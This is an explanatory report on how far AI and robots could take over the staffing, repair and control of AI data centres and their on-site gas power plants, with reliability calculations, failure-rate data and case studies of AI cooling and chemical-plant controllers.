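# Running data centres and power plants without people: what it would require of AI and robots

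## What people do at a data centre and its power plant

A data centre is a building full of computers and the equipment that powers them, cools them and connects them to each other and the outside world. Data centres for artificial intelligence hold tens of thousands of specialised processors, called GPUs or AI chips, and the largest draw as much electricity as a city. Connecting such a large load to the grid often takes years, so many developers now put a gas-fired power plant next to the building. This is called "behind-the-meter" power because the generators are on the customer's side of the electricity meter. Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?*, expect such plants to power about 3 GW of computing in the United States by the end of 2026.

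Software already handles much of the minute-to-minute control at these sites, and people do the rest. The industry cannot hire enough people, so it matters how much of their work AI and robots could take over. *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) found that 53% of operators had difficulty filling open jobs with qualified candidates, up from 46% a year before. How much of the work can be automated also affects what AI could do without people, since AI systems run on hardware that people maintain.

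### From the generator to the chip, and the heat out again

This section describes the jobs at an illustrative site with 100 MW of computing and 50,000 AI chips, or 2 kW per chip including the memory, networking and power supplies around it. Fortune (2026) puts the price of a chip at $25,000 to $40,000, so the chips alone cost between $1.25 billion and $2 billion. Seven 25 MW gas-fuelled generating units supply all the site's electricity, and five must run to carry the full load.

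Those five produce 125 MW, of which the computers use 100 and the cooling, pumps and electrical losses take 25. Dividing the total by the computers' share gives the power usage effectiveness, here 1.25. That is better than the average of 1.52 that Donnellan and colleagues report, though new buildings routinely reach 1.3 or lower. At 1.52 the same computers would need 152 MW, slightly more than six units can produce, so all seven would have to run, leaving no spare.

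Sites of this kind exist or are being developed. Mount Vernon News' *PowerConneX 1 project in New Albany gets approved* describes a 120 MW gas plant in Ohio that will serve one neighbouring data centre with no connection to the grid. Holbrook and colleagues describe a 1.4 GW campus for OpenAI in Shackelford County, Texas, which runs on more than five hundred gas engines of 4.25 MW each. Using many small engines makes each failure less serious, but it also means more machines to maintain.

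The gas burns in a turbine or a piston engine, which turns a generator. A controller adjusts the fuel from moment to moment so that output matches demand. A simple, separate protection system shuts the machine down when it passes a safe limit, whatever the controller commands. The current then goes through switchgear, a row of cabinets with large circuit breakers. The breakers open automatically when too much current flows, and people or software can open and close them to reroute power. Transformers lower the voltage before the power reaches the computers.

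Batteries sit at two points along this path. Large ones near the generators absorb swings in the chips' demand and make up the shortfall when a generator stops unexpectedly. A 250 MW off-grid gas plant for Meta in Ohio will have 116 MW of batteries for these purposes, according to the American Public Power Association. Smaller ones closer to the computers are part of the uninterruptible power supply (UPS), which keeps power flowing while a transfer switch moves the load from a failed source to a working one. The power ends up in racks, the steel cabinets that hold the servers. At 100 kW per rack, the site would have a thousand racks. In most ordinary data centres, a typical rack draws less than 10 kW.

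Data travels through optical cables. A plug-in module called a transceiver at each end of a cable converts electrical signals into light or back again. The site has 200,000 transceivers, four for every chip.

Nearly all the electricity that enters a chip leaves it as heat. In the densest racks, liquid flows through metal plates against the chips. Pumps push the warm liquid to a heat exchanger, which transfers its heat to a separate loop of water. That water carries the heat outdoors to cooling towers or chillers. If the pumps stop, the chips must slow down or switch off, even if they still have power.

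Equipment on these paths has failed when it stops doing its job, whether it has broken or switched itself off. Repair is anything that gets it working again, from a restart to a replacement. Redundancy is equipment beyond what the load needs, which lets the site keep running through one or more failures. Engineers call the number of units the load needs N, so the illustrative plant, which has two spare units, is N+2. In a survey of operators by Donnellan and colleagues, 44% most commonly install twice the power equipment they need (2N), and another 40% install one spare (N+1).

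Redundancy only provides time to make a repair. If two units are down and nobody is there to fix them, one more failure would cause the illustrative site to lose part of its load. Spares don't protect against a common-cause failure, in which a single event disables several supposedly independent items at once. For example, all seven generators would stop if the gas supply failed.

### The work along the path

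Suppose a breaker opens at night and cuts one of the two supplies to a row of racks. The servers keep running on the other supply, but dozens of alarms arrive from the breaker, the UPS and every power unit in the row. An operator at a screen has to identify the alarm for the event that set off the others. The breaker may have opened because of a short circuit further down, wear or a wrong setting. Closing it onto a short circuit can start a fire, so a technician first walks over to look for scorching and take electrical measurements.

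If the breaker itself is at fault, somebody must switch it out of the circuit before anyone touches it. They open the breakers on either side, lock them open, test that the metal is dead, and connect it to earth. The technician fits the new part, and the team then reverses the steps. Doing a step out of order can kill someone or cut power to the hall.

Most serious data centre outages start in this electrical chain. Of 85 operators who told Donnellan and colleagues what had caused their most recent damaging outage, 56% named power. In a companion survey of power-related outages, 39% involved UPS failures, 34% transfer switches and 28% generators, so the equipment meant to keep the load running is often what fails. 89% of operators with a damaging incident thought that better management, processes or configuration would have prevented it. This is a weak argument for removing people, because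 an automatic system also needs correct configuration and procedures, and people now write both.

Tasks in the racks are smaller and much more numerous. A technician reseats a cable, cleans the end of an optical fibre, swaps a transceiver, or presses the power button on a server that has stopped responding over the network. According to a count cited by Information Age, such rounds of the floor take up 80% of many workers' days. Even if only one transceiver in a hundred failed each year, the illustrative site would need 2,000 replacements, more than five a day. People also replace servers that still work. Operators in the Uptime survey keep a server for around 41 months, and at that rate people would remove and replace about 40 chips' worth of equipment a day.

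At the power plant, people spend more of their time inspecting. They walk round the machines, listen, look for oil under a flange, and compare a gauge with the reading on the screen. The job combines work at the control desk with manual repairs. O*NET OnLine's *Power Plant Operators*, the US government's list of tasks for the occupation, includes both adjusting the controls to generate a specified amount of power and "tightening leaking gland or pipe joints".

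Some of the work has little to do with machines. *AI Data Centers Create Local Jobs* (Pitcock, 2026) lists security teams who keep watch around the clock, and logistics staff who receive shipments and order parts. People also have to let contractors in, check that they work on the right machine and sign off the result. Others deal with fires and leaks. If coolant leaks above live equipment, someone has to decide quickly what to shut off first. Diesel stored for backup generators is another hazard. Julie Toth, an economist at the Australian research body CEDA, told Information Age that this fuel is one reason some human supervision will always be necessary. "Always" may be too strong, since detectors and automatic valves already help to manage the hazard, but at present a person still has to be responsible for it.

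### How many people it takes

*Data Centers in Virginia* (JLARC, 2024), a study by the state legislature's audit commission, includes company representatives' descriptions of the staff of a typical building. Quartz (2026) and Information Age collected the staff numbers that developers have promised for named sites. NAES's *Elwood Energy* covers a large gas plant in Illinois that runs when demand is high, and the Scioto Post covers Bluegrass, a planned off-grid gas plant in Ohio that will supply factories.

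| Site | Permanent jobs | Construction jobs | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical 250,000 sq ft data centre, Virginia | about 50, about half of them contract workers | about 1,500 at the peak | JLARC |
| Abilene, Texas | at least 57 by contract | 4,000 at the peak | Quartz |
| Microsoft, La Porte, Indiana | up to 600 | 2,000 | Quartz |
| Meta, Louisiana | about 500 | about 5,000 | Quartz |
| The same Meta site | 1,000 | 7,500 | Information Age |
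| Western Downs, Queensland | 1,400 direct, 2,100 indirect | not given | Information Age |
| Elwood gas plant, 1,350 MW | 15 | not given | NAES |
| Bluegrass gas plant | 30 | about 500 | Scioto Post |

The Abilene figure is a legal minimum. Crusoe alone, one of the developers there, plans to hire more than 100 people, including turbine plant operators. Pitcock, a senior vice-president at Oracle, claims that a site typically employs over a thousand people once operations grow. He was writing to persuade communities to welcome such sites, which is a reason for caution, but differences in site size explain much of the disagreement. A thousand people at a campus like the 1.4 GW one in Shackelford County would be about 70 per 100 MW.

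Contractors are harder to count. Fortune reports a US Chamber of Commerce figure of fewer than 200 local jobs for a typical data centre. According to the vendor Classet's blog, the Chamber's number is 157 and includes outsiders such as electricians on maintenance contracts and the diesel supplier. Compared with JLARC's figure of 50, that would mean about two people outside the building for each one inside. The Queensland developers' forecast works out to one and a half. These ratios are rough because they come from different samples and define "indirect" jobs differently. Still, a site that no longer needed its own staff could continue to depend on a larger number of outside workers.

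A total of 65 to 130 people seems a reasonable guess for the illustrative site, with 50 to 100 at the data centre and 15 to 30 at the power plant. Filling one post day and night takes 168 hours a week, which is the work of about five people after allowing for leave and sickness. The site would therefore average between 13 and 26 people present at a time, with more by day than at night. By the same ratio, the 15 employees at Elwood, which has nine turbines, can fill at most three posts day and night.

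### Four degrees of human absence

"Without people" can mean several things, depending on which work people have stopped doing. Much confusion comes from switching between these meanings.

| | Operating decisions | Physical repairs | Parts, fuel and new robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unstaffed site | people, from a distance | people, on visits | people |
| Self-operating site | software | people | people |
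| Self-maintaining site | software | robots | people |
| Self-sufficient AI | software | robots | AI-run industry |

Unstaffed sites, which the trade calls "unmanned" or "lights-out", have existed for a long time. Data Center Knowledge's *What Is an Unmanned Data Center, and Should You Use One?* says that the most common are small facilities in places where sending technicians regularly would be impractical. Microsoft went further with a data centre on the seabed off Scotland, where 12 racks ran for 25 months with no human intervention, according to TechTarget's *The road to automation*. Any repair would have meant bringing the equipment to the surface. The illustrative site has about eighty times as many racks as Microsoft's and generates its own power.

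Remote control of gas turbines is even older. Yokogawa's *Unified Operator Interface Solution Enables Remote Operation / AGL Hallet Power Station, Australia* describes a system from around 2002 for running up to 12 turbines from Melbourne, more than 900 km away.

We found no complete site that operates itself, but Power Magazine's *Autonomous Power Generation*, an article sponsored by the manufacturer Siemens Energy, describes a Volkswagen power plant whose gas turbines can run for up to 72 hours without operators on site. The plant monitors itself, responds to abnormal conditions and can shut itself down. People elsewhere still set its power output, and this account comes from the seller. Data-centre operators are wary of even this much automation. In a survey by Donnellan and colleagues, 31% said they would let a properly trained AI adjust equipment settings, such as cooling temperatures,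 within fixed limits, and 16% would let it change the configuration of mechanical and electrical equipment.

No self-maintaining site exists. Meta is testing robots that plug in cables and press power buttons, but no robot crew looks after a whole data centre, let alone its generators. Self-sufficient AI doesn't exist either. The term comes from Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts the course of AI, and means AI systems and supporting industry that could keep running and growing if every human died.

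Facilities sold today as "unmanned" belong in the first row of the table. According to TechTarget, some managers use "lights-out" only for nights and weekends, with staff back in the morning. Data Center Knowledge says people often help to operate unmanned facilities over the network and visit them for maintenance. GE Digital's *Remote Operations* (2020) advertises "zero-staff", remotely managed gas units at an unnamed customer. At Leipheim in Bavaria, a 300 MW plant that Siemens Energy presents as a showpiece, the operators work 150 km away and three maintenance staff remain on site.

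Count as an intervention any human action, remote or physical, without which a site would have failed or stayed degraded. By that definition, these arrangements move interventions elsewhere and perhaps make them rarer, but do not remove them. Doug Adams, who runs NTT's data-centre business, told Monsanto in *Some cloud experts say lights-out data centers are a bright idea* that unmanned facilities were once the norm, and that operators brought staff back as sites grew larger and more complex. He thinks leaving a data centre unattended around the clock "could be very dangerous".

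The dependence on people is clearest when an unstaffed site loses contact with its operators. Andrew Robson of Siemens Energy says in Power Magazine's *How Remote Operations Centers Are Reshaping Power Plant Operations* that several independent links, by cable, mobile network and sometimes satellite, make a total loss of contact unlikely. If all the links fail, the company sends an operator to the plant, and if the operator is slow to arrive, the fail-safe system shuts the unit down.

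This is sensible for a plant that feeds a national grid, because other plants can take over. The illustrative site has no other plants. It can run without two of its seven units, but a lost connection would affect all seven at once, and a rule that stops each machine safely would then cut power to every chip in the building.

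## Setting the reliability target

A site without people needs one target for the share of the year it must run at full load and another for how long it must go between interventions. A site can meet the first target and still need frequent interventions, because a busy repair crew can keep poor equipment running almost continuously.

### What two spare generators provide

Availability is the share of time an item is able to do its job. It depends on how long the item runs between failures and how long each repair takes:

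availability = MTBF ÷ (MTBF + MTTR)

Mean time between failures (MTBF) is the average running time from one failure to the next. Mean time to repair (MTTR) is the average time from a failure to the item's return to service. Suppose that each gas unit at the illustrative site runs for an average of 2,000 hours before it fails, and that a repair takes 105 hours, a little over four days. Its availability is then 2,000 ÷ (2,000 + 105), or 95%. These are round numbers chosen for the example, and operators have little experience to check them against. *Annual outage analysis 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk, 2026) describes the risks of large on-site power plants run by data-centre owners as not yet clear.

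The site needs five of its seven units. If they fail independently, the binomial formula gives the chance that at least k of n units are working at a given moment:

P = Σ C(n, i) × Aⁱ × (1 − A)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to i = n

Here A is the availability of one unit and C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i units from n. If each unit is available 95% of the time, all seven work 69.8% of the time, exactly six work 25.7% of the time, and exactly five work 4.1% of the time. The site therefore has enough power 99.6% of the time and is short for about 33 hours a year. With five units and no spares, it would be short for nearly 2,000 hours a year.

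During a shortage, four units still produce 100 MW of the 125 MW the site uses, so the control system could avoid a blackout by switching off a fifth of the load. But on these assumptions, the 33 hours would come from shortages that happen about once a year and last a day and a half on average.

Faster repairs help a lot, because the site is short only when three units are broken at the same time. If repairs took 31 hours instead of 105, the 33 hours would fall to about one. The calculation also assumes that work starts immediately on every broken unit. If a single robot crew had to repair units one at a time, the site would be short for about 220 hours a year.

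The seven units need about 29 repairs a year between them, or one every 12 or 13 days. If the repairs stop, the spares run out quickly. On average, the first failure comes after 2,000 ÷ 7 = 286 hours, the second after another 2,000 ÷ 6 = 333 hours, and the third after another 2,000 ÷ 5 = 400 hours. Only four units are then left, after a total of 1,019 hours, or about 42 days. Keeping two units switched off until needed would stretch this to 50 days, provided they never failed while idle and always started. Running an eighth unit alongside the others would add only ten days to the 42.

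Forty-two days is an average, so anyone planning to leave the site alone would want a margin. The site would have a 36% chance of being short of power by day 30. For a 90% chance of keeping full power, it could go only about 15 days without a repair. Even the 15-day figure is slightly optimistic, because the calculation treats a failure as equally likely in every hour, while real machines become more likely to fail as they wear out.

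### Failures with a shared cause

The 99.6% figure depends on the generators failing independently, but in practice they share a gas supply, control software, weather and maintainers. Engineers often represent common-cause failure with the beta-factor model, in which a fraction β of each unit's failures affect every unit at once and the rest affect that unit alone. If each unit is out of service for a fraction U of the year, here 5%, shared causes stop the whole plant for a fraction βU of the year. The binomial formula, with (1 − β)U as each unit's downtime, gives the additional shortage from separate failures.

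| β | Hours a year with fewer than five units | Hours of these with all seven stopped by a shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33 | 0 |
| 1% | 36 | 4 |
| 5% | 50 | 22 |
| 10% | 68 | 44 |

At a β of 10%, the total doubles and the site has no power at all for 44 hours a year. If failures were independent, all seven units would be down together for about a fortieth of a second a year. These values of β are illustrations, and the table assumes a shared failure takes as long to repair as a single one. A brief loss of gas pressure would end sooner, while a design fault that damaged every machine could take months to repair.

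Adding generators is a poor defence against failures that share a cause. An eighth generator would cut the shortage from 33 hours to about 3 if failures were independent, but only from 68 hours to 46 if 10% of failures had a common cause (β = 10%).

Data centres have had many failures with shared causes. In Microsoft's data-centre networks in 2009 and 2010, most equipment had a duplicate ready to take over. Gill and Jain found in *Understanding Network Failures in Data Centers* that this redundancy reduced the median loss of traffic by at most 40%. When many links failed on the same day, the cause was usually a software upgrade, and one upgrade covered several data centres.

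*Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) covers 855 days of records from Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois with 1,168 GPUs. The connections between its GPUs alone produced an error about every seven hours. Yet none of Delta's eight system-wide outages came from a GPU error. Three came from the network, two from the shared file system, two from maintenance and one from a tornado that disturbed the power supply.

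Identical parts can also have the same defect. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a bug in the built-in software of solid-state drives (SSDs) at Meta that caused a growing number of them to stop accepting new data.

A single AI system controlling all seven generators would add another shared cause of failure, and so would a robot that made the same mistake on each machine it serviced. Using separate controllers of different designs and staggering maintenance would lower β, but a problem with the shared gas supply could still stop all seven units.

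### Errors during repairs

A repair has many steps. If each of n steps succeeds with probability p and any error spoils the job, the whole job succeeds with probability pⁿ. A 20-step repair therefore succeeds 82% of the time if each step is 99% reliable, and 98% of the time if each step is 99.9% reliable.

If each step succeeds 99% of the time, about five of the 29 generator repairs a year would go wrong, compared with fewer than one at 99.9%. Of the site's 2,000 transceiver replacements a year, about 360 would go wrong at 99% and about 40 at 99.9%. Limiting that to one a year would require each step to succeed 99.9975% of the time. A site can tolerate a few dead transceivers, however, so it makes more sense to reserve the strictest targets for jobs where an error could stop a generator or start a fire.

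Robots can do better than these figures if they notice and correct their own mistakes. Suppose that each step succeeds 99% of the time, and that the robot detects nine in ten of its errors and retries each of those steps once. Each step is then about 99.9% reliable, and the whole job succeeds about 98% of the time. This works only for mistakes the robot can correct, such as a half-seated cable, and not for those it can't undo, such as closing a breaker onto a short circuit.

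Botched repairs also create more repairs. If each attempt causes r new failures on average, F original failures require F ÷ (1 − r) repairs. At r = 0.18, the 2,000 transceiver jobs become about 2,440. At r = 0.5 they become 4,000, and at r = 1 the robots never catch up. For the generators, if 18% of repairs fail and have to start again, the average repair takes 128 hours instead of 105, and the yearly shortage grows from 33 hours to 56.

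There is good evidence from Facebook that careless repairs do damage and that simple checks can prevent it. In *Large Scale Studies of Memory, Storage, and Network Failures*, Meza (2018) analysed seven years of incidents in the company's data-centre networks and found that routine maintenance was the largest known cause, at 17%. Before 2014, engineers often repaired network devices without first moving traffic off them, so any mistake affected live services. In 2015 they tightened the procedure for one type of large switch, adding a check, which a robot could also make, that the traffic had moved before work began. Between 2014 and 2016, the average time between incidents for that type rose about a hundredfold.

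### How often the computing equipment fails

The best public data on failures in AI hardware come from training runs. Thousands of GPUs work in step on a single job, so a fault in any one of them usually stops the job, and the operator records why. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's paper on its Llama 3 language models, covers 54 days of training on about 16,000 GPUs. The job stopped unexpectedly 419 times, or about once every three hours. Faults in the GPUs and their memory caused 268 of these stops, or 64%, by the paper's counts, although the percentages it lists for these faults add up to 58.7%.

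Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters*, followed two of Meta's research clusters for 11 months. If each server fails r times a day on average, a job that uses N servers has a mean time to failure of

MTTF = 1 ÷ (N × r)

At the larger cluster's failure rate, this gives 1.8 hours between failures for a job on 16,384 GPUs, the same order of magnitude as the three hours in the Llama 3 log. Salpekar and colleagues report a lower rate for a more recent job on about 32,000 GPUs. The table applies each rate to the illustrative site, which would have 6,250 servers with eight GPUs each.

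| Source of the rate | Failures per 1,000 servers per day | Failures per day at the illustrative site |
|---|---|---|
| Larger research cluster (Kokolis and colleagues) | 6.5 | 41 |
| Smaller research cluster (Kokolis and colleagues) | 2.3 | 15 |
| Llama 3 training (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*) | 3.9 | 24 |
| Later job on 32,000 GPUs (Salpekar and colleagues) | 2.3 | 14 |

Estimates for larger clusters mostly fall in the same range. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) cites a projection of one failure about every 30 minutes for 100,000 GPUs, which would mean 24 a day at the illustrative site. Salpekar and colleagues estimate one every 18 minutes. That is hard to reconcile with the rate from their own 32,000-GPU job, which would mean a failure about every 50 minutes if each server has eight GPUs. The 18-minute estimate does match the rate of the larger research cluster.

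Few of these failures need a person immediately. In the Llama 3 run, only three of the stops required significant manual intervention, and software handled the others. But the broken hardware still needs to be repaired or replaced. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites IBM's experience that 2% to 5% of the hardware in its AI clusters failed each month, and that many of the failures needed repair by the vendor. If that percentage is a share of servers, hardware would break in four to ten of the illustrative site's servers each day.

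Some human actions in these records are unrelated to failure. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) reports that engineers interrupted training jobs 9,582 times over three months, mainly to change the code or try new settings. These interruptions do not count as interventions, since the jobs would have continued without them.

The causes of failure vary between clusters. The next table scales two of Meta's logs to a year at the illustrative site. It counts interruptions, many of which are fixed by a restart rather than a new part.

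| Cause | At the Llama 3 rate | At the rate of the later 32,000-GPU job |
|---|---|---|
| GPU faults, excluding memory | 3,100 | 390 |
| GPU main memory | 1,500 | 1,200 |
| Network switch or cable | 740 | 280 |
| SSD | 60 | 230 |
| Power supply | 60 | not listed |

Meta's engineers cut GPU faults to about an eighth of their earlier level by fixing particular defects and removing faulty chips early. Over the same period the SSD figure nearly quadrupled, partly because of the drive bug. The figure for power supplies probably understates how many fail, since servers normally have more than one and can keep running when one fails.

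Cui and colleagues found GPU memory to be more than 30 times as reliable as the rest of the GPU, but in Salpekar and colleagues' log it is the most common cause of interruptions. The two studies may differ because they covered different chips. Most of the Delta data come from Nvidia's older generation, and *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites a finding that the newer H100 has memory errors 3.2 times as often as the older A100. A failure rate measured on one generation is therefore a poor basis for setting a target for the next.

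Failure rates also vary over time within a single cluster. In the larger cluster that Kokolis and colleagues studied, the rate ranged from about 2.5 to about 17.5 failures per 1,000 servers per day. The main cause was a driver bug at one point and a few servers with bad network links at another. Adding a new health check often made the rate appear to rise because it revealed previously unnoticed faults. New clusters can have especially high failure rates. *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025) reports that fixing recurring faults cut the daily failure rate of a cluster with thousands of GPUs from 2% to 0.1%. A site that had to run without people from its first day would face the higher rate with no staff to reduce it.

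For optical links, the published figures are much further apart. According to *The Ghost in the Datacenter*, Alibaba found that 0.057% of the links between servers and their nearest switches fail each month, which implies a mean time to failure of nearly 150 years. *MCCL* (2026) cites a calculation that assumes five years for the same kind of link. On that assumption, the first failure in a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would come in less than half an hour. If the illustrative site's 200,000 transceivers form 100,000 links, Alibaba's rate gives about two link failures a day and the five-year assumption gives 55. Alibaba's figure deserves more weight because it comes from equipment in use. Replacing 1% of transceivers a year, or more than five a day, is cautious compared with Alibaba's rate but not extravagant.

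Manufacturers' figures for single parts are a poor substitute for such records. They are usually given in FIT, where one FIT is one failure per billion hours. A transceiver with a 1% annual failure rate has about 1,140 FIT. *VCSEL-based CPO for Scale-Up in A.I. Datacenter. Status and Perspectives* (2026) gives 0.03 to 0.07 FIT for one maker's lasers. Even with eight such lasers in every transceiver, the site would lose only about one transceiver a year to laser failure. If the 1% rate is roughly right, nearly all transceiver failures therefore have other causes. The same paper cites Meta's finding that links last about five times longer between failures when the optics are built in beside the switch chip instead of plugged in.

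The servers and the generators need different targets. Delta's servers were available 99.5% of the time, which at the illustrative site would mean about 31 servers out of service at any moment. At IBM's failure rates, the site would lose between a fifth and nearly half of its servers in the first year if nobody repaired anything. An operator might choose to leave them broken. In the 42 days that the generators last on average without repair, the site would lose only about 3% to 7% of its servers. The power plant therefore limits how long the site can run alone, and improving generator repair would extend that time far more than improving server repair.

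### Whether human error leaves with the people

Surveys of data-centre outages seem to offer a strong argument for automation. In Uptime Institute's 2026 resiliency survey, 92% of 220 respondents said human error had contributed to their significant outages over the past three years. They split almost evenly between calling it a minor, moderate or major contributor. The most common form, named by 59%, was staff failing to follow procedures, and machines ought to be good at following them.

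Donnellan and colleagues, who report these figures in their outage analysis, treat human error as a contributing factor, not a root cause, so the 92% figure doesn't show that removing people would prevent that share of outages. They point out that when a generator fails to start after a maintenance mistake, operators usually record a power failure. The share of damaging outages that operators blamed on power fell from 54% in 2024 to 45% in 2025, but the later year had only 96 answers, so the drop could be chance.

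Many human errors also happen long before an outage, and these would remain after the staff had left. Respondents blamed incorrect procedures, poor installation and flaws in the building's design. A robot would carry out an incorrect procedure as written on every machine, turning one person's mistake into a common-cause failure. Respondents also blamed understaffing, a problem that removing people would do little to fix.

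Meza's data from Facebook give a rough estimate of how many network incidents automation could prevent. Accidents, such as unplugging the wrong device, contributed to 11% of incidents, misconfiguration to 13% and maintenance to 17%. A machine that never made these mistakes would have prevented at most 41% of the incidents, plus an unknown part of the 29% whose cause nobody determined. That would be a large improvement, but less than half of what the 92% figure seems to imply.

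Facebook's experience shows that automation can reduce incidents. Its newer network design, which reroutes traffic and repairs common faults automatically, had about a third as many incidents per device as the older one. Meza attributes much of the difference to the automation, though the newer switches were also simpler.

Automation has also caused serious outages. In late 2025, a defect in the software that manages network addresses for an Amazon database service spread incorrect records, and thousands of companies lost services, many of them for hours. Among 74 respondents who had major outages in their computer systems, 53% named software or firmware faults as a common cause, and 51% named configuration and change management. Uptime Institute (2026) warned in a press release that "more automation can cause different classes of problems".

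Outage surveys also don't count the failures that people prevent. Uptime keeps a confidential database of incidents at its members' sites. Most of these incidents never became outages, some presumably because a person noticed something odd and acted. A site without people would need software that could do the same, or some of today's near misses would become outages.

Even a large drop in errors could leave a site no better off if recovery became slower, because downtime depends on the ratio of repair time to running time. In late 2025, a mistake during cooling system maintenance at a CyrusOne data centre disrupted financial trading around the world for 11 hours. Robots that made such mistakes half as often would cause just as much downtime if they took 22 hours to recover from each one.

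## Controlling cooling and power automatically

Software already keeps a data centre's cooling water at the right temperature. People decide what that temperature should be, watch for trouble and take over when the automatic controls can't handle a problem. A self-operating site would need software to do those three jobs too.

### From sensor to shutdown

Sensors in the illustrative site's cooling loop measure the water's temperature, pressure and flow. A local controller compares the temperature with a target, called the setpoint, and moves a valve to bring the two together. Most local controllers use PID (proportional-integral-derivative) control, which Nicolas Minorsky proposed in 1922:

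valve position = Kp × e + Ki × ∫e dt + Kd × de/dt

Here e is the gap between the measured temperature and the setpoint. The first term responds to the present gap, the second to a gap that persists, and the third to how quickly the gap is changing. An engineer chooses the three constants. PID is simple and dependable, but it reacts only after the temperature has moved.

A supervisory layer above the local controllers chooses the setpoints and decides which pumps and chillers to run. It usually follows fixed rules, such as starting a second chiller when the first nears its limit. Some industrial plants add advanced process control, which uses a mathematical model of the plant to update the setpoints. According to Yokogawa (2022), a Japanese maker of control systems, experienced operators still have to suspend automatic control when something like a sudden rainstorm upsets the process.

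The protection system sits outside both layers, with its own sensors and its own way of stopping a machine.

The layers work at different speeds. Suppose the site's cooling loop holds 1,000 tonnes of water and the cooling towers stop while the chips are running at full power. The 100 MW of heat would warm the water by about 1.4°C a minute. A supervisory program that acts every five minutes might not respond until the water was 7°C warmer, so a local controller has to start the backup equipment.

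Electrical faults leave even less time. A breaker has to interrupt a short circuit within a fraction of a second, so a local device makes that decision. Losing a generator leaves slightly more time. If three units are down and the site is 25 MW short, batteries can fill the gap while software suspends computing jobs. Cutting 20 MW of computing eventually reduces cooling and losses by another 5 MW, but the cooling load takes minutes to fall. Covering the full 25 MW for five minutes would take about 2 MWh of battery. A fixed list of jobs to suspend would work, so this doesn't require AI.

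### Google's cooling controller

A learning program is more useful in the supervisory layer, where settings can be combined in an enormous number of ways. In 2016, Google and DeepMind, an AI laboratory Google had bought in 2014, introduced a program that recommended cooling settings to data-centre staff, and DeepMind reported a 40% saving. Two years later, the program took direct control at several data centres, as MIT Technology Review reported in *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018). Gamble and Gao explain in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (2018) that operators had found the recommendations too much work to carry out by hand.

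Every five minutes the program took readings from thousands of sensors. Neural networks predicted how different combinations of settings would affect energy use and temperature. The program discarded combinations that broke a safety limit or whose effects were too uncertain, then sent the best remaining settings to the data centre, where the local control system checked them against its own limits before applying them.

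If the program broke a safety limit, control passed automatically to a neutral state. Operators could also switch the program off at any time and return to the ordinary rules. This fallback would be valuable at a site without people, since the rules can keep the cooling running on their own.

Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, describe a similar program in enough detail to show how the safety filter works. In reinforcement learning, a program learns from experience which actions earn the most reward, in this case the lowest energy use. Theirs tries about 100,000 combinations of settings at each step. Several neural networks, trained from different starting points, predict the result of each one. The program keeps a combination only if

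μ + ασ ≤ u

where μ is the average prediction, σ is how far the networks disagree, u is the limit and α sets the degree of caution. Suppose the limit is 25°C and α is 2. A prediction of 24.2°C with a σ of 0.3 passes, because the sum is 24.8. With a σ of 0.5 the sum is 25.2, and the program rejects the combination. The filter works only if the networks disagree when they are wrong. If they all make the same mistake, an unsafe action can pass.

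Google's savings grew from 12% when direct control began to around 30% nine months later. Its engineers had kept the program within a narrow operating range, giving up some savings for safety. Luo and colleagues, from DeepMind, Google and the equipment company Trane, saved 9% at a university and 13% at a building with shops, flats and a clinic. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) warns that such percentages are not always comparable and may be little help in predicting what another operator would save.

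For a site without people, how long the controller can run before somebody has to step in matters more than how much energy it saves. If cooling at the illustrative site took 20 MW, a 30% saving would cut the total load from 125 MW to 119 MW, which would still require five generators. The building trials were not designed to measure how long a controller can run without intervention. To compare their program fairly with the ordinary rules, Luo and colleagues alternated between the two daily for three months, so the program ran the plant for only about a day at a time.

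### Trials in chemical plants

Some of the longest published runs come from chemical plants. In early 2022, Yokogawa and the chemical company JSR let a reinforcement learning program control part of a distillation column for 35 days. The column separates butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber, from substances with similar boiling points. Operators had been adjusting two valves by hand because neither PID nor advanced process control had coped with the effects of the weather.

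Yokogawa trained the program on a simulator of the column. Operators then entered the valve positions it proposed before the program controlled the valves directly. Staff monitored the run, and the plant kept its existing emergency shutdown systems. Yokogawa reports that basically no human intervention was necessary. But Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* quotes plant staff who recalled several phone calls from operators asking whether they could stop the program, which was moving the valves in ways they hadn't thought of.

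After nearly a year of further operation, ENEOS Materials, which had by then taken over that part of JSR, adopted the program permanently. Yokogawa (2023) reports that the plant ran stably while the outside temperature varied by about 40°C, and that it used 40% less steam than under manual control. Yokogawa also claims that the same AI model stayed in use after the plant was modified during a maintenance shutdown. This seems to conflict with the company's later account, in which a modified version of the model took over after the shutdown. If the model needed changes, the trial is weaker evidence that a controller can keep working after its plant is modified without an engineer's help.

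The plant's staff were not worried about the AI failing, because they could stop it and return to normal operation, which for these valves meant moving them by hand. The plant therefore depended on people as its fallback, unlike Google's data centres, where automatic rules could take over.

ENEOS, the parent group's oil company, has applied AI to larger equipment with the developer Preferred Networks. A two-day trial in 2021 led to continuous AI operation of a butadiene unit from January 2023, according to Preferred Networks' *ENEOS and PFN Begin Continuous Operation of AI-Based Autonomous Petrochemical Plant System* (2023). A year later the companies began using AI to run a unit that separates crude oil. Preferred Networks' *ENEOS and PFN Begin World's First AI-Based Autonomous Operation* (2024) describes an AI system that adjusts 13 valves at once and keeps the unit stable when the type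 of crude oil changes. ENEOS says both systems are in regular operation.

At Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, several learning programs jointly control the removal of acidic gases. Yokogawa (2025) reports early results including about 5% less electricity use and a "significant decrease in operator manual intervention". Manual intervention is the right thing to measure, but Yokogawa gives no number for it. All of these plants also have staff who can handle whatever the AI doesn't control.

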